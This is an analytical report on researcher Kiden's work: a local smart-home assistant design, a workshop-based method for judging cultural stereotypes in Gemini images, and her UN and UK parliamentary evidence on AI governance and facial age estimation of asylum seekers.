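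A user says a wake word, such as "Blueberry", and then a loose request such as "make the room comfortable". The assistant first checks the routines and settings stored on the device. If nothing matches, a small language model (a program trained on text) works out what the user probably wants and writes a plan in a fixed format. Another program turns that plan into commands for the heating or the lights. The plan needs a fixed format because a thermostat accepts an instruction in only one form, and a language model may word it differently each time.

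If the user answers "No, warmer", the assistant adjusts the temperature and records the correction. A second, very small model later extracts the preference from the correction, so the assistant's interpretation of "comfortable" gradually moves closer to the user's. Everything runs locally, so the assistant keeps working if a cloud service fails or closes.

CCAIS describes the design as private and trustworthy but gives no test results. The closest figures are in *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026), a paper on a similar assistant by Southampton colleagues of Kiden, who is not a co-author. In conversations of several turns, AdaHome kept to the user's preferences 88% of the time, against 52.5% for a system that added past preferences to each request. This measures whether the software remembers what users tell it, which is only part of whether people would trust it. Local storage does little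 to protect people's privacy from others in the same home. A record of one person's requests could show a partner or parent when that person was in and what they were doing, much as a sensor on the Dundee fridge might have.

### How AI pictures a culture

Participants in AI Otherwise doubted that they could change anything, but those in another of Kiden's projects, on text-to-image models, changed the research plan. These models produce pictures from written descriptions, and earlier studies had found that the pictures tend to follow Western norms. The team, from Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London, wanted to measure how well the models handle other cultures. Gisela Reyes-Cruz of Nottingham led the project, according to RAi UK. The project's paper, *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), has 14 authors, four of whom contributed equally.

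The team began by examining 27 earlier studies to see what AI researchers measure when they claim to measure culture. Most used stand-ins such as nationality, skin tone, food, clothing or festivals, and only a few combined demographic, material and non-material ones. The team planned to expand these stand-ins into a longer list and use it as a benchmark, a standard test that scores each model.

In March and April 2025 they took the list to three online workshops with 34 people, 29 of whom described themselves as experts in a relevant subject. The participants generated images with Google's Gemini, added missing items such as gait, hairstyles and tribal marks to the list, and discussed how to judge the results.

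Several participants, especially the specialists in cultural studies, warned against any universal test. Whether an image is acceptable depends on its use, and the team had asked them to compare pictures for a history book with pictures for a fantasy novel. It also depends on who is judging, because an outsider may not notice that a garment belongs to a neighbouring country. Participants often felt that an image was "kind of off" but couldn't say why, so a checklist would have missed the problem. Some feared that developers could satisfy the items that can be counted and ignore how a community felt. One participant advised the team to "go back to the communities", which gave the paper its title.

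The team dropped the benchmark. Kiden described this to Parliament as a failure of communication between technical and social researchers: technical people expect percentages and rankings, while the experts saw culture as subjective and qualitative. The experts still accepted that some things can be counted or rated, and the method the team eventually developed uses both scores and discussion.

In that method, evaluators first write down who they are and what they expect to see. They generate at least three images from each agreed prompt, such as a person or a birthday party in their country. They rate each image for realism, stereotypes, demeaning content and their own emotional response, then discuss the ratings with others from the same culture.

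The team tried it on eight countries, with 39 Gemini images for each. Team members judged images of their own countries, joined by 16 outside evaluators. The paper's total of 59 participants from 19 countries seems to include these team members. Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images, and about half of those were also demeaning.

Uganda had the worst result, with 60% of images rated demeaning. Gemini showed only rural scenes and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One Ugandan evaluator objected that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025", and another feared that such pictures would put off tourists. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every image of Switzerland but nothing demeaning, because the country uses the same idealised scenery to attract tourists. A benchmark that counted only stereotypes would have ranked Switzerland's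 results as the worst.

The discussions also explained disagreements within groups. Only the one Swiss German evaluator noticed that some "Swiss" people were wearing Bavarian lederhosen. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, evaluators' average agreement was 0.53 for Pakistan, 0.28 for Uganda and slightly below zero for Nigeria. Averaging the Nigerian group's scores would have hidden an objection from its only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria. Two men accepted an image that she found demeaning.

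The percentages for each country are rough because there were so few raters. Uganda's figure comes from about three people, presumably including Kiden, and a different three might have produced a very different number. The researchers found evaluators through personal contacts, all the prompts were in English, and the method treats each country as having one culture. Gemini images made close together were sometimes suspiciously alike, possibly because Google's system was reusing earlier work, but the researchers could not check this from outside. The figures also describe Gemini as it was in 2025.

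The Swiss and Nigerian examples show directly what the scores would have missed, so they support combining scores with discussion more strongly than any of these numbers support their own conclusions. Kiden and colleagues recommend that researchers publish who did the rating, and that developers design their systems to prompt users for more detail or offer several different pictures when a request is vague. Some workshop participants wanted users to be told when a model lacked information about a small community, instead of being shown an invented picture. The researchers were willing to let participants redirect the study, but only Google can make those changes to Gemini.

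## What has she argued about how AI should be governed?

Kiden argues that people can assign responsibility for an AI system at each stage of its life cycle, from idea and design to maintenance, and that discussion of the rules should start during design. Her views appear in four documents. She was the sole author of a 2020 paper on gender and AI in Africa. She was then first author of a response to the United Nations, which has 25 authors, and of written evidence to the UK Parliament, which has eight, so some of the recommendations in these two may not be hers. The fourth is the oral evidence she gave to Parliament in October 2025.

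### Gender and AI in Africa

Research ICT Africa, which had hosted Kiden's Ford-Mozilla fellowship, later made her a fellow of its Regional Academic Network on IT Policy. The network began in January 2017 with research on cloud computing in African public services and turned to AI in 2019, according to Research ICT Africa's *Regional Academic Network on IT Policy (RANITP)*. Kiden worked on AI and gender, while other fellows studied digital identity, ethics and data protection. Microsoft supported the network.

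Her paper *Gender and artificial intelligence readiness in Africa* (Kiden, 2020) came out on 4 November 2020. Readiness usually means how well a country's skills, data, networks and laws prepare it to use AI. In the subtitle, she asks whether new technologies can "address an unequal playing field", so she took the inequality as given and left open whether technology would help.

The institute had planned a case study on this subject. Chenai Chair, who announced the series, pointed out that an all-male panel had discussed AI at the Africa Internet Governance Forum in Khartoum. She was also concerned that developers were focusing on automating low-end work, most of which women do. In a separate brief for the institute, *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data*, Sey and Ahmed (2020) found very little African research on the subject, so Kiden had few African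 studies to build on. They urged governments to collect separate data on women and men.

### The response to the United Nations

In late 2023 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and invited comments. RAI UK asked its partners to contribute to a reply. Thirteen people answered a survey, and 20 joined a video call on 22 February 2024 to collect ideas on an online whiteboard. Volunteers then drafted the sections of the reply.

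The reply, *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024), called for legally binding rules alongside voluntary ones, because self-regulation lets companies choose cheap options with little accountability. It also recommended that countries regulate any system people use on their territory, even if the company behind it is registered elsewhere. This matters most to countries such as Uganda, where people use many systems run by foreign companies.

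Their main example of weak accountability was the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty software showed money missing from local branches, leading courts to convict more than 900 of the people who ran them. It is a good example of institutions trusting a computer over a person, but the software, Horizon, was an accounting system, not AI.

Several other recommendations concern countries and people with less power:

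- Governments should pay for broadband and electricity as well as AI itself.
- Standards bodies should not take rules written in richer countries and apply them unchanged to poorer ones.
- Communities should have a choice of ways to control data, such as cooperatives that pool it or trustees who look after it for them.
- Schools should teach children about AI from primary level, although understanding a system does not always let people avoid it. Nobody can opt out of facial recognition in a public street.

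The group also supported an independent scientific body on AI, similar to the UN's climate panel, provided it was protected from conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but the idea was already in the interim report, so the group deserves little credit for it.

The reply is not fully consistent. It calls for binding law but also describes adding new legislation as "far from desirable" and recommends adapting existing arrangements. Both positions are reasonable, and different people may have drafted them. The reply also says universities should assess regulation without financial ties to big technology companies. By that standard, readers of Kiden's 2020 paper should know that Microsoft supported her fellowship, although this does not show that the company influenced it.

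### Written evidence on the government's AI plan

In September 2025, Kiden and seven colleagues sent evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Their expertise included law, asylum policy and computer science, and the references give some idea of who contributed what. The passage on legal responsibility draws heavily on work by Vahid Yazdanpanah, and the one on asylum seekers cites research by Ingi Iusmen. The part about bringing designers and policymakers together is closest to Kiden's own field.

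Much of the evidence is about the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's 2025 programme for expanding the use of AI. The eight researchers welcomed the plan but thought it did too little to protect human rights. For example, it proposed public datasets for AI research without explaining how to respect the consent of people whose data the government already held. It also gave people no way to challenge a decision made with AI. And it treated copyright as an obstacle to growth, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects authors' interests.

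They also distinguished between a safe tool and a safe use of it. The government's AI Security Institute concentrates on dangers such as misuse and attempts to get round a system's safeguards. A tool could pass all its tests and still violate someone's rights if, for example, an employer used it with biased records to choose between job applicants.

### Judging the age of young asylum seekers

The most detailed example in the evidence is the plan, announced in July 2025, to use facial age estimation on asylum seekers who say they are under 18 but whose age officials doubt. Ministers intended to introduce it in 2026, after more testing.

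Developers train such a system on millions of photographs. It learns which patterns, such as skin texture and the distances between facial features, tend to go with which ages. It then uses those patterns to estimate the age of a person in a new photograph.

Banks and online shops already use similar technology, but their task is easier. If a system is typically wrong by two and a half years, a shop can ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, and most adults will still get through without trouble. An asylum official has to separate people of 17 from people of 18, many of whom have no reliable documents. Raising the threshold lets more adults pass as children, while lowering it puts more children in the adult system without the protection they are entitled to.

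Kiden and her colleagues' main concern is that the errors will affect some groups more than others. Trauma, violence and malnutrition can age children early, so a system trained on the faces of people with safer lives may overestimate the age of a child who has fled a war. Kiden also told the committee that a system trained on faces from sub-Saharan Africa might misjudge someone from the Indian Ocean region.

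The argument about trauma is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The main study cited, a 2020 review by Colich and colleagues, covered signs of ageing such as early puberty and changes in cells and the brain. It didn't test whether software overestimates the ages of traumatised children from their faces. That is a reason to test the software on young refugees whose ages are known. Critics say nobody has independently evaluated the technology in broader real-world settings.

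The evidence also doesn't compare the technology with the present system. It cites a 2024 report by the Refugee Council and two other groups, which describes how the Home Office had wrongly treated children as adults before it had this technology. A program might make fewer mistakes than officials do, or it might make the same mistakes with more apparent authority. It is hard to tell without figures for both the program and the officials.

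The eight researchers called the technology experimental and asked the government to use it cautiously, in line with the duty under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to put the child's interests first. They did not ask for a ban, set a maximum error rate or say what should happen when the software and a social worker disagree. An appeal process would be an obvious safeguard, but although they complained that the Action Plan lacks one, they did not propose it for this case.

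### An example in favour of AI

Kiden used age assessment as an example again on 29 October 2025, when answering a question meant to bring out the benefits of AI. The exchange is in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), a transcript the witnesses had not had a chance to correct, so individual words may be wrong.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, asked whether AI could help disabled people overcome barriers. Kiden said she would instead ask whether introducing AI would support or infringe their rights. He asked whether it might do both, and she answered "No." When he pressed her for any positive example, she described the problems with age assessment, and Sobel concluded that she was "basically saying no".

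Kiden was sensible to ask what a tool will do in a particular case before praising it, but she could also have given an example. Her own AI Otherwise study included an agent that let two disabled friends share a virtual holiday. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster on the same panel, couldn't think of an example either, though he was sure one must exist.

### Who is responsible at each stage?

Baroness Kennedy, a member of the committee, asked how anyone could be held responsible when one company writes an algorithm, another adapts it and a third sells the product. Kiden replied that each stage can have someone in charge. She said designers should work with the people who will use the system to find out what they need, and those who train it should use data from as many relevant groups as possible. A public body that buys it can set conditions and refuse to pay if the developer does not meet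 them. She added that "it is not happening right now".

Buyers may have the most immediate power here, because a government department can put conditions in a contract without waiting for a new law. In the age-assessment case, the Home Office could refuse any system whose developer had not tested it on young people from the regions most applicants come from. But the Home Office would then be enforcing the conditions on its own purchase, and it also wants to save money.

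Kiden added that if a system failed, "you will know" whether the fault lay in training, design or later changes. This is much more confident than the written evidence, in which she and her colleagues say that harm can rarely be traced to a single actor. They imagine a harmful failure after a software update across the UK. One user's settings might turn out to have caused it, even though the developer who issued the update would be the obvious suspect. They want investigators to separate possible causes from actual ones, and suggest that automated reasoning could help.

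The written version is more convincing. If a system wrongly judges a child to be 19, the cause might be the training photographs, the threshold the Home Office chose, or an official who ignored other evidence, and it could easily be all three. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on AI and society, told the committee that bias in a large model spreads to every product built on it, and that the organisations using those products can't check for it. Fong doubted that anyone could apportion blame for a decision the system cannot explain.

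Still, a duty can be useful even when blame is hard to trace. Developers can be required to test for bias before anyone is harmed, and an inspector can check whether they did. The written evidence distinguishes "backward-looking accountability" from "forward-looking responsibility", and Kiden's stage-by-stage approach works better for the second.

### Skills, sectors and measures of safety

The UK mostly leaves AI to the regulators of each sector, such as medicine or finance. Kiden told the committee that these regulators lack the necessary skills and need training. Birtwistle agreed that they were struggling, but described problems that training would not solve. Recruitment and much of the public sector have no regulator for AI at all, he said, and the equality watchdog had said that its budget limited what it could do.

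Kiden thinks the rules for AI should depend on how it is used. She compared chatbots, self-driving cars and age assessment, which can all do serious harm but in different ways and to different degrees. In the written evidence, she and her colleagues suggest that insurance or compensation could cover minor harm in less critical areas. In healthcare or aviation, they would treat acting without knowing the consequences as a breach of duty.

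She also said that even technical experts do not know what a good measure of safety is, and that the same is true of trust, responsibility and accountability. Her project on how AI depicts different cultures had shown her how hard it is to agree on such measures. This is a fair warning against a single safety score, but it is too broad to apply to every kind of AI. Researchers can count a self-driving car's crashes per mile, or check an age estimate against reliable birth records. Deciding how many errors are acceptable is harder, and is as much a political choice as a technical one.

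### Is it good to be second?

When the session's chair asked where AI regulation worked well, Kiden said it was hard to tell because countries take such different approaches. She said the African Union was combining what works in different regions, and that the UK's approach would also have to be unique. The African Union example partly weakens her point about uniqueness, because it suggests that governments can borrow from one another even if they cannot copy a whole system.

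She then cited Missy Cummings, an American professor who studies autonomous vehicles, as saying that it is sometimes good to be second. "We may not have to rush," Kiden said, adding that it would be nice to wait and see what happened. But in the same answer, she mentioned reports of people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots and said that regulation might be necessary.

Fong wanted the UK to explore the question "carefully and urgently". He described a Norwegian man who had struggled to get any redress from the company whose chatbot had falsely accused him of murdering two of his children. Fong proposed a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies and officials can try out a technology before wider use.

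Birtwistle argued more fully against waiting. He said researchers already understood current risks well, such as discrimination by automated systems, and that the less certain dangers were mostly at the frontier of the technology. Parliament, he said, could begin with rules it would need anyway, such as requiring the largest companies to disclose more. It could also give regulators a reserve power to withdraw products from sale. In his institute's research, 72% of people said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

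Kiden's remark also fits poorly with her call for earlier intervention. At the end of the session she complained that regulation seems to come only at deployment and maintenance, and said the conversation might need to start at the idea and design stages. The written evidence recommends the same, along with scenario planning to help people imagine the best and worst outcomes before they happen.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a country could take its time over a general AI law while requiring officials and engineers to discuss each new system early. But companies and departments keep designing systems while Parliament waits, so every year of delay produces more systems that missed the early discussion. By October 2025, the UK also no longer had to wait for others to legislate first, because the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024. Birtwistle's approach would serve Kiden's aim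 better than waiting.

In closing, she advised the government to ask why it needed AI in a particular case, what the benefits and risks were, who was responsible at each stage and what success would look like. The Home Office's main reason for using AI in age assessment appears to have been cost. The written evidence attributes this judgement about cost to the independent borders inspector, but Kiden correctly attributed it to the Home Office when she spoke. This matters because an inspector's support would be more independent than a department's support for its own plan.

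### What the committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights held its last evidence sessions on 25 February 2026, when it questioned Meta, Microsoft and the minister for AI, according to its announcement at the time. It published its report on 14 September. By then Sobel, who had pressed Kiden for a positive example, was its chair.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law covering the whole supply chain and life cycle, and for a single regulator with enforcement powers. Sobel said that no country, including the UK, had an approach fit for purpose, and that AI could improve the protection of human rights. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the report makes 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that claim to read people's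 emotions and a duty on developers, as well as users, to check for risks. The government had two months to reply, so its answer was due in mid-November.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights shares Kiden's emphasis on the life cycle, and arranged its chapter on existing protections by stage: before, during and after deployment. One heading in that chapter covers the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm, which is closer to her written evidence than to her oral evidence. The single regulator goes further than her call to train existing regulators, though it could still apply different rules to chatbots and cars. Birtwistle had also asked for duties on developers early in the process, so the committee did not necessarily take the idea from Kiden.
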